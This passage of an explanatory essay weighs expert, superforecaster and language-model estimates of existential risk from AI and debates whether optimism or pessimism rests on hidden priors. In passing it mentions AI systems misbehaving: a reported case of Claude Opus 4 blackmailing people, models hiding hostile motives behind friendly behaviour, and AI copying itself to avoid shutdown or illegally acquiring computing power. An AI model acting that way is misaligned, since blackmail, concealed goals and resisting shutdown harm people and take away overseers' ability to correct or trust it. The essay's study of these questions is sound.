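### A tournament that paid for accuracy

Survey respondents have little reason to think hard about their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to give participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament a reason by rewarding accurate forecasts and arguments that persuaded others. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and subject specialists made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change from June to October 2022.

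The groups still disagreed by about a factor of ten. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues list the tournament's median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 in the journal version of their AI researcher survey. Superforecasters gave 0.38%, AI experts 3%, and general existential risk specialists 4.75%. The expert groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval around the AI experts' median runs from about 0.5% to 10%.

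The AI experts' 3% is close to the survey's 5%, especially since the tournament's question was narrower because it counted only extinction and set a deadline. The large gap is between people who work on AI and the superforecasters. That gap was wider still in a smaller follow-up project in 2023, for which the organizers chose people who disagreed.

Because the groups differ so much, writers can quote very different numbers from the same tournament. Lohn quoted the superforecasters' 0.38%. A month later, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that forecasters in the tournament estimated "roughly a 3% chance", which is true only of the AI experts.

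### Smaller disasters and nearer deadlines

The newest expert surveys mostly cover events less severe than extinction or permanent loss of control. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For one round in 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts (computer scientists, economists, people in industry and think-tank researchers), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

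The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world where it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

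| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress (median expert) | Rapid AI progress (median expert) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To get a single figure from the table, a person also has to estimate how likely each world is. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance would get 4% by 2100.

The panel doesn't supply those weights. The institute first reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But the experts had estimated what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fits best, and a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that no probability follows from this. Someone who answers 23% might be sure that 23% of panelists will say so, while someone else might see a 23% chance that all of them will. The institute corrected its wording.

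Panelists' forecasts seem to be moving toward the right-hand column. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months before spring 2026.

In LEAP, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. So superforecasters generally think AI is likely to cause serious harm, but their low estimates in the tournament show that they doubted such harm would grow into extinction.

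The most alarming numbers come from a Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues ran in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments carry on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical safety measures in place, the panel gave five risks more than a 10% chance each.

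These figures have little to do with p(doom), because the study counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. By Carlsmith's comparison, $100 billion is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The figures are also means, so a few very worried experts can raise them. They can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap. Eighteen independent 10% risks would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely, but here an AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

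### Why 241 language models agree on 10%

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question from the first row of the 2023 survey, word for word (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it had. The median was 10.0%.

The models' estimates varied far less than those of the 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers. In 88% of their answers, the models selected loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, rather than options such as deliberate misuse.

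Agreement among these models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges, because the models almost certainly didn't assess the question separately. They learned from much of the same writing, which probably includes the 2023 survey and articles about it, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Their 10% estimate lies between the researchers' median and mean, about where a summary of published opinion would put it. Kauk thinks the models' estimates probably reflect published opinion and are further shaped by how companies train models to behave.

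If the models are repeating their training data, they would give 10% whether or not catastrophe is coming. The likelihood ratio is then 1, however many models are surveyed, so someone who has already taken the human surveys into account should not change their estimate.

Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as a plain average of human writing. Estimates rose with price, from about 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, and expensive models tend to be more capable. Models that reasoned for longer also gave higher upper limits, though their best guesses hardly changed. Perhaps the estimates of capable models reflect real information about what AI can do. But the companies that sell expensive models may train them differently, and newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones. Kauk suggests asking a model that was trained without published estimates, and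 an answer of 10% from that model would be much stronger evidence.

Some AI systems are now very good at forecasting, which makes the models' opinion harder to ignore. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes systems that do about as well as superforecasters on a standard set of questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

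Those systems predicted events that people could soon check. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still need to learn how the systems' performance declines on other kinds of question. Many of the best systems are also specialized forecasting tools, whereas Kauk's models answered a single prompt without web access. Equal skill doesn't produce equal estimates here, since the models' 10% is 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The tournament's narrower definition and deadline can explain only part of that gap.

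### Whose forecasts deserve weight?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. The first three are scores on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
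|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the other group did. This is a good reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of how fast AI will advance.

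The same experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, experts by more. Experts may expect more technological change than superforecasters do, which would explain why they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple forecast that nothing would change.

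More recent evidence on AI points the same way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd reports that his own March 2025 article, which many people accused of buying into company hype, also gave figures that were too low for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026.

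Some forecasts of AI progress have been close, though, and others have predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey that asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for most of the other tests were fairly close too. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who are both very worried about AI, overestimated its speed. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 came at about 65% of the speed their scenario had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

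The Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate people were not consistently more or less worried, so the tournament data don't support the conclusion that superforecasters must also be wrong about catastrophe.

One explanation is that an estimate of catastrophe depends not only on the speed of progress but also on how hard alignment is, whether people notice trouble in time, and whether a misaligned system could defeat them. The skeptics in the 2023 project expected very capable AI by 2100 and still thought catastrophe very unlikely, so they could have predicted AI's arrival decades too late and kept most of their reasons for that view.

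The speed of AI progress matters to anyone who was relying on having plenty of time. Suppose a forecaster accepts the LEAP experts' figures of 2% without rapid progress and 10% with it, and raises the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 60% after seeing the past two years. Their estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 2.8% to 6.8%. This is a substantial change, but much smaller than the gap between superforecasters and existential-risk specialists.

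A record of accuracy about catastrophe itself would be more useful, but even humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly provide one. The superforecasters put the probability of survival at 99.62% and the AI experts put it at 97%, so survival would favor the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

There is no good reason to rely on only one of these groups, and the exact weights matter less than the tenfold disagreement suggests. Weighting the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts equally gives a 1.7% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Giving the AI experts three times as much weight, because they forecast AI progress more accurately, raises it only to 2.3%. These figures use forecasts from 2022 and leave out permanent disempowerment, so a current estimate that includes it should probably be higher.

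## Is optimism or pessimism a hidden assumption?

People can read the same surveys, test results and history and still give estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of ten. Each side often explains this by saying that the other made up its mind before looking at the evidence. Optimists accuse pessimists of believing in an apocalypse and then collecting reasons for it, while pessimists accuse optimists of believing what they would like to be true.

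To say that someone's optimism or pessimism is a hidden assumption is to accuse them of letting their prior settle their final estimate, and of presenting that estimate as a conclusion from evidence when no evidence would change it much. Simply having a prior isn't enough to justify the accusation, because everyone has one. The accusation could apply to someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at either 1% or 99%.

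### Can anything count against pessimism?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues argue that no possible observation would contradict the pessimists' theory. They accept that Yudkowsky and Soares can't produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they think a good theory of how training shapes an AI's motives should also predict something about the weaker systems that people can already study. They say Yudkowsky and Soares didn't expect AI with today's abilities to be so easy to make friendly, then claimed their theory had allowed for it all along.

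Barnett and colleagues think the idea that friendly AI models are hiding hostile motives shouldn't be taken seriously without specific evidence. In the same way, when a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office, generosity and a plot to poison everyone would both explain it, but nobody takes the plot seriously without such evidence. They call the book's method closer to theology than to science, and say that even belief in a flat Earth at least started from something people saw.

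Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, adds that believers in inevitable doom have not said what evidence would prove them wrong. Gyges thinks they should have changed their minds when language models picked up human values fairly easily, and when modern AI turned out to need far too much electricity and hardware for anyone to build a world-beating system in a basement. Because they didn't, Gyges infers that their position was never based on evidence. That inference is too hasty for pessimists in general, since some, including Hubinger and Dalrymple, did lower their estimates. Gyges does name such evidence, and would worry more if AI became much more energy-efficient.

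Bayes' rule gives a more exact test than falsifiability. A person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each result is:

probability now = (chance of the result × probability if it happens) + (chance of no such result × probability if it doesn't)

To illustrate how informative a question can be, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried person who gives catastrophe a 25% chance. There is a 20% chance of a finding that would lower the estimate to 6.2%. Without it, the estimate rises to 29.7%, which keeps the weighted average at 25%. At least half of each group in their 2023 project had a question that was roughly as informative or more so. So the worried participants, at least, could say what would make them less worried.

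The same rule applies to Yudkowsky and Soares. The online resources for their book list six kinds of AI misbehavior, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They say the list looks just like what a theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behavior is rare and recognizably human, and they point out that Hitler was a person. Whoever is right, anyone who counts misbehavior as support for pessimism has to count good behavior against it, at least slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, since they call a chatbot's friendliness "not very much evidence" about its motives rather than no evidence.

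Optimists can break the rule too. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to fix AI's problems as they appear. An optimist who agrees could treat a well-behaved model as evidence that this works, and a badly behaved one as a problem developers can now fix. If both make the optimist more confident, no model's behavior could count against the optimist's view.

One reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argued that some dangers may not appear until models are very capable, so the case for them has to be partly logical. The reader also complained that when researchers do produce deception in an experiment, critics dismiss the setup as artificial.

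### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of objection in a 2024 parable, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. Bernie Bankman runs a fund that has paid back 144% to everyone who withdrew after two years. The fund's spokesperson tells a crowd to trust what they can see and ignore theories about Bankman's motives. An Epistemologist replies that "Bankman is honest" is also a theory about something nobody can see. A fraudster would also pay the first investors, to attract more.

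The spokesperson then boasts that his prediction could fail within two years, whereas the Epistemologist can't say when the fund will collapse. The Epistemologist replies that the chance of refuting a theory quickly is no reason to believe it, and gives the example of a coin found in the street. If the coin is fair, the theory that it always lands heads has a 50% chance of failing on the first toss, while no single toss could refute the theory that it is fair.

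This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that unfalsifiable means false. But a theory that makes risky predictions also gains more support when they come true. Each heads doubles the odds that the coin always lands heads, so ten in a row multiply those odds by 1,024. A theory that fits any behavior by current models gains no support from their behavior. The unfalsifiability charge is therefore partly right, because people who hold such a theory with 95% confidence must have gotten that confidence from a theoretical argument or from their prior.

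The fund and cookie examples are persuasive because people already know the base rates. Investors know that steady returns of 20% a year are very hard to earn honestly, and office workers know that colleagues almost never poison each other. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems that became strong enough to take over. The parable explains why years of good behavior might mean little, but it can't be used to estimate how likely scheming is. It is also unfair to many optimists. A later reviewer of the parable looked for people who argued that AI won't kill everyone because it hasn't yet, and found none. Barnett and colleagues, for example, rely instead on a theory about how gradient descent shapes motives.

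Yudkowsky also holds that people can sometimes predict how something will end without predicting when. His example is someone running blindly toward a cliff, who may or may not have fallen five seconds from now. Similarly, an atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say in which minute. But physicists know the half-life because they have timed many such atoms, and the runner's friends can see the cliff. A confident prediction about the ending still needs evidence available beforehand.

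### Long lists and unlimited forces

Another complaint is that refuting any particular argument doesn't end pessimism, because there is always another argument. Gyges recommends an essay by the blogger 1a3orn about "undefeatable" arguments for AI doom, and concludes from it that having many arguments is not a merit in itself. Gyges suspects that people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is catchy than because any one argument convinced them. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, by someone who puts the risk at 2–20%, criticizes long lists of claims that never form a single logical argument.

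Many arguments can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 1% estimate of catastrophe and hears ten arguments, each of which would raise the odds by half. If the arguments are independent, they multiply the odds by about 58, and the estimate rises to 37%. If all ten depend on one assumption, such as that an AI will have a single fixed goal, they may raise the estimate little more than one argument would, to about 1.5%. A reader who counts ten arguments without checking whether they share an assumption can therefore overestimate the risk by a factor of 25.

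Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, suspects a different bias. Her "weak guess" is that people who worry about AI treat any force, however small, as if it were unlimited. On her account, they assume that if something pushes AI systems toward having goals, the systems will soon be as goal-driven as possible, and that a law is worthless unless it would stop every dangerous project. She adds that this diagnosis may well be unfair.

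The size of a force can matter much more than its existence. Suppose AI helps to improve AI, and each round of improvement leads to another that is *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the total improvement is 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) times the first round, which is twice the first round if *r* is 0.5 and ten times if *r* is 0.9. The total grows without limit only if *r* is at least 1. If we know only that AI helps to improve AI, we know that *r* is above zero but not how large it is.

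Not every pessimist makes this mistake. Carlsmith, for instance, gave an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build dangerous systems. Optimists make the opposite mistake when they treat any obstacle as sufficient to prevent catastrophe, for example by assuming that AI adoption is bound to be slow enough because factories were slow to adopt electricity.

### Childhood, comfort and money

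Critics also look for hidden assumptions in researchers' personal histories. Carlsmith describes how Yudkowsky stopped trusting his Orthodox Jewish parents when he rejected their religion. Yudkowsky writes that the experience broke his trust in the sanity of the people around him, and that nobody starts to become a good reasoner until this happens. In his fiction, Harry Potter has loving parents but never feels able to rely on their decisions. Carlsmith thinks that society's acceptance of death further damaged Yudkowsky's trust. He also remarks that one way to have no parents is to decide that everyone else is a child compared with you. Before examining anything AI developers have built, a person with this history might already expect them to fail.

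Others attribute the views of pessimists as a group to psychology or self-interest. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council says the warnings resemble earlier prophecies of apocalypse and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties" than as a guide to policy. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a list of objections, includes the idea that people invent AI doom because they need something like a god. The commentator daveshap, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, says that Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark mistook fame for proof that they were right, and that their income and status now depend on "selling doom".

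The case against optimists is at least as easy to make. Believing that things will be fine feels good. When Carlsmith talks with people who aren't worried about AI, he sometimes feels relief from a tension he hadn't noticed. Optimism also lets people do nothing, since they can assume that somebody else will fix the problem. In an interview that Koçak and colleagues analyze, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. To a critic, this sounds like faith that somebody will always find one in time.

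Money is another possible reason for optimism. Bankman's spokesperson wants people to extrapolate from past payments because he is selling the fund, and Yudkowsky plainly has AI companies in mind. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run such a company, and their essay opens by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world. Agreeing with those critics would be expensive for them.

But people also use money to explain alarm about AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* argues that OpenAI sells its products partly through alarm, because a technology that could end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. If the profit motive can explain both calm and alarm from a company's leaders, we can't use it alone to judge whether what they say is true.

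Both sides have better replies than accusing the other in return. LeCun can point to actual countermeasures, and others can check whether they came in time and whether the damage was reversible. Barnett and colleagues say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares as religious leaders, and they go on to discuss the arguments. Yudkowsky's Epistemologist recommends debating how the world probably is, which is good advice for Yudkowsky too. Carlsmith points out that "optimists are engaged in wishful thinking" is a factual claim that needs evidence.

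### When the origin of a belief matters

Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Yudkowsky argues that many motives could produce the same good behavior in training, and the strength of that argument doesn't depend on who thought of it. If his childhood made him more likely to look for failures that other people miss, it may even have helped him find some.

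The origin of a view does matter when people are relying on someone's word. Suppose a company's spokesperson would call a new model safe 95% of the time if it were safe, and 90% of the time if it weren't. The statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so a listener who was 50% confident that the model is safe should move to 51%. A pass from an independent tester who would pass 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones has a ratio of 3, enough to move the same listener to 75%. If the spokesperson publishes the full test results and anyone can repeat the tests, the spokesperson's motive stops mattering because the listener no longer has to trust them.

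By the same reasoning, testimony is stronger when it goes against the speaker's interests. Garriga-Alonso's optimism led him to leave a career that depended on alarm. Hubinger warned about extinction while working at a company that sells AI. Anyone who accepts Techdirt's theory will discount his warning, but it is hard to see how saying that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence would help sales.

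Motives can also affect which arguments exist. Someone whose job is to find dangers will find more arguments for danger than for safety, even if they argue honestly, and a company's research staff may do the reverse. A reader who finds twenty arguments on one side and five on the other should ask how many people were looking for each. A difference in effort is a reason to search for missing arguments, but it doesn't change how good the existing ones are.

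Explaining the source of someone's confidence has a limited effect, even when the explanation is correct. If somebody proved that Yudkowsky's 95% estimate came entirely from his upbringing, other people should stop treating his confidence as evidence and return to the estimate they held before hearing his, which might be 2% or 40%. The same applies to an optimist whose confidence turns out to come from owning shares.

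### What podcast guests leave unsaid

Koçak and colleagues looked for unstated assumptions in interviews with Lex Fridman's podcast guests from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models analyzed each interview independently, and a third combined their results. The models found 1,943 conclusions and listed the premises behind each, including those the argument needed but the guest never stated. About 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise.

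For existential risk, the researchers compared nearly every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and found about 7,500 contradictory pairs. For each pair, they then identified the root disagreements, those that don't merely follow from another disagreement.

| Type of premise | Left unstated (all topics) | Share of premises (existential risk) | Share of root disagreements (existential risk) |
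|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 32% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 5% | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 9% | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 43% | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests often left their values unstated, but values caused few of the disagreements about existential risk. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether friendly AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. Guests almost always stated their forecasts, which caused a quarter of the disagreements.

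The study also found that optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premises on any given topic, which gives little support to the idea that only one side argues for its view. Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt more need to explain themselves.

An unstated premise isn't necessarily a hidden prior. Someone who says "the bridge is icy, so drive slowly" leaves out that ice is slippery because everybody knows it. The 76% therefore reflects how people talk more than how many of them rely on a hidden prior. The language models also filled gaps on the assumption that each guest was being coherent, so they may have supplied a sensible premise where the guest had only a hunch. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 reconstructed arguments without reservation,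 but they checked them against summaries of the interviews and couldn't check what the guests privately believed.

The method also doesn't measure how confident anyone was before hearing the arguments. "AI will improve gradually" might be the conclusion of years of research or a guest's starting assumption, and it would count as a forecast either way. The study can identify the premise on which two people disagree, but not why each of them holds their view of it.

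### Eight weeks of argument

If hidden assumptions divide people, a long and careful discussion might expose them. Rosenberg and colleagues tried this in their 2023 project by having the 22 participants read, forecast and debate for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would usually be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's mind.

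The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about five percentage points, but the debate may have caused little of this change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

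Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Predictions about the next few years don't explain it either. Learning the answer to the question about AI systems copying themselves and avoiding shutdown, one of the best cruxes, would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The two groups also wanted different evidence. Skeptics mostly wanted to know about new lethal technologies and actual cases of AI seeking power, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research.

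The two groups disagreed most about the longer term, mainly about how soon AI will far exceed people at everything that matters, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society will respond. Broader outlooks underlay these disagreements and had shaped each group's starting point. The skeptics expected change to be slow, while the other group compared humanity to species that humans have wiped out.

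This is the best evidence that priors matter a lot here. Moving the median skeptic to 20% would have taken evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and eight weeks of discussion produced nothing close to that. But people can also keep disagreeing because they interpret evidence differently. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, so the same argument had a likelihood ratio near 1 for them and a higher one for the worried group. Stubbornness or loyalty to friends could produce a similar result. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect their peers to have good reasons, but they couldn't rule out social pressure.

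The participants weren't typical, either. The organizers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and found the worried ones through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The results show how persistent a large disagreement can be among people like these, but not how much of an ordinary person's estimate comes from a prior.

### One evening at Harvard

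The audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed in March 2026 changed its views more in about an hour than the skeptics had in eight weeks. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising objections he had collected from colleagues. Of the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

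The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from one range to the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The answers from before the talk are better evidence of hidden priors. People who had heard only a little about the arguments gave estimates similar to those of people who had heard a great deal. The arguments can't have contributed much to the newcomers' estimates of nearly 50%. Those estimates may have come from news about AI, a general distrust of technology companies, or whatever led people to attend a talk on this subject. Some people may have picked the middle range because they had no idea.

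The newcomers, who raised their estimates the most, also gained the most confidence in them. We would expect this if they had heard strong evidence for the first time, but also if they had heard a persuasive speaker and nobody equally persuasive on the other side. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him. Also, nobody asked the audience again a month later.

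A better test would randomly assign people to hear either Soares or an equally skilled optimist first, then have each group hear the other speaker. If the order made a lasting difference to their views, the first talk would have given people a prior that they were calling a conclusion.

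## Can evidence settle the question, and what if it cannot?

Eight weeks of debate barely changed either group's views in the 2023 project, and better evidence might have changed them more. But *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, argues that evidence short of a catastrophe may never lead such groups to agree.

### Probabilities that depend on the framework

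The essay calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific approaches would get roughly the same number from the available evidence. The chance that a giant asteroid hits Earth is canonical, although no human has ever seen such an impact. Astronomers can track asteroids and agree on how gravity moves them, so people who start with different guesses soon reach similar estimates.

With AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself. The essay compares each side's outlook to a programming language, in which some ideas are short to write and others long. In one standard model of ideal reasoning, a theory's starting probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, so it depends on the choice of language. Suppose there are only two theories, one predicting catastrophe and the other a good outcome. In a language designed for describing misaligned AI, the catastrophe theory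 takes 100 bits and the other takes 105. The five-bit difference makes the starting odds of catastrophe 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. In a language designed for describing institutions and medical progress, the lengths might be reversed, which would make the probability about 3%.

The essay doesn't conclude that any number is as good as any other. A programmer can always write a translator between two languages, and the translator's length limits how far the priors based on them can differ. But for very different outlooks, that limit may be too loose to help.

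Evidence ordinarily makes the prior less important, but the essay argues that this fails here because both theories predict the same history up to the present. Another year without disaster fits both a theory in which people always keep control of AI and one in which they lose it in 2040. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so both people keep their priors. The essay calls this "evidential screening" and says that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't end the disagreement.

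### Do the rival theories predict the same things?

The essay's mathematics doesn't establish this premise. Its appendix defines screening as a property a problem may have and proves what follows if a problem has it, but whether AI risk has that property is a factual question.

The claim about a thousand safe years is true only of some theories. Suppose a pessimistic theory gives superhuman AI a 5% chance of causing catastrophe in each year after it arrives, and an optimistic theory gives it 0.1%. Two hundred safe years would be more than 20,000 times as likely under the optimistic theory. If survivors can count their own survival as evidence, someone who began 97% confident in the pessimistic theory would end up about 0.1% confident in it.

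Safe years before such AI exists are much weaker evidence, and the essay has a good point here. If the danger begins only with far more capable systems, we should expect safety until then, just as we would if the hopeful theory were true.

But the absence of catastrophe isn't the only evidence available, because the two sides make some different predictions about what would happen before one. Theories about how training shapes motives also predict how weaker models will behave, and Hubinger lowered one of his estimates when the trouble he had considered possible didn't appear. People can rescue a failed theory by adding an exception, but under the essay's rule, that makes the theory longer and so less probable. An exception that takes ten bits to write would divide the theory's prior by about 1,000. However, nobody can count the bits in a real theory of AI, and a theory that predicted late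 trouble from the start needs no exception.

Scientists have also judged unprecedented dangers from knowledge of related subjects. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a less reassuring case, the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954. Its designers expected a 6-megaton blast and got 15 megatons, and the unexpected fallout killed people. AI researchers have much less theory than those physicists had, so they should expect larger errors.

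The premise is most plausible for one part of the dispute, whether alignment stays easy or trouble begins only in stronger models. It is much less plausible for the dispute as a whole.

### When one event pushes people in opposite directions

New evidence may also increase disagreement. In the essay's hypothetical example, a model finds many zero-day exploits, software flaws that attackers can use before anyone has fixed them. A fearful person might conclude that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control it, while a hopeful person might expect the scare to make governments regulate AI in time.

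Two people can agree on how likely the discovery is under every theory and still change their views in opposite directions, as the table shows with invented numbers. Their disagreement doesn't have to mean that either is mistaken, even though the essay's appendix says that likelihood ratios don't depend on a person's framework.

| Theory | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of finding the exploits | Fearful person's prior | Hopeful person's prior |
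|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities outrun control | 60% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Early scares lead to strict safety rules | 10% | 80% | 10% | 50% |
| AI improves too slowly to cause early scares | 30% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Before the discovery, the fearful person gives catastrophe a 43% chance and the hopeful person gives it 23%. Afterward, their estimates are 49% and 20%. Both now think it less likely that AI is improving slowly, and each shifts most of the probability they had given that idea to the theory they already favored.

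They can still check whether the scare leads to strict rules. Suppose governments impose such rules within a year. Both people had considered this 80% likely if early scares work, 10% likely if AI is outrunning control, and 20% likely if progress is slow, so their estimates would fall to 29% and 12%. The discovery had widened the gap between them from 20 to 29 percentage points, and learning that strict rules followed would narrow it to 17.

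The essay recommends choosing such evidence in advance. Both sides would name an observable event that must happen before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power, and agree on whether seeing it should raise or lower their estimates. This would make it harder to reinterpret a result afterward, but it wouldn't guarantee much agreement. Both groups in the 2023 project thought it would be bad news if AI systems could copy themselves and evade shutdown, yet learning whether they could would have closed only about a twentieth of the typical gap between their estimates.

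The essay also objects to definitions such as "the permanent loss of humanity's potential". To confirm that a loss is permanent, an observer would have to watch forever in case humanity recovers. Any test that ends in finite time must therefore misclassify some futures. But the essay proves only a minimum error. This minimum halves with every bit added to the definition, so it may be far too small to matter to an estimate of 5% or 50%. Forecasters can also avoid the problem by asking about extinction by 2100, or about a collapse that lasts a million years.

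### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more practical objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, but they don't think governments should rely on estimates of existential risk from AI. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them an explanation too. Narayanan and Kapoor examine three ways to give that explanation.

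Induction estimates a risk from similar past cases. Car insurers can use records of past accidents, and although choosing a different set of records might change a driver's estimated risk by 20%, the estimate would still be accurate enough for insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to support such an estimate. They don't think we can use animal extinctions or the industrial revolution to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

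Freitas-Groff's historical estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which supports those who say such estimates are imprecise. But a wide range can still be useful, because governments often need to know only whether a risk is above some level. If engineers could say only that a bridge's chance of collapsing this year was somewhere in that range, the city would have good reason to close it until they knew more.

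Deduction estimates a probability from a model of how something works. For asteroids, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics helps them estimate how often larger ones occur and how much damage they would do. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a brain, but this assumption is much less certain than the physics of impacts, and it doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

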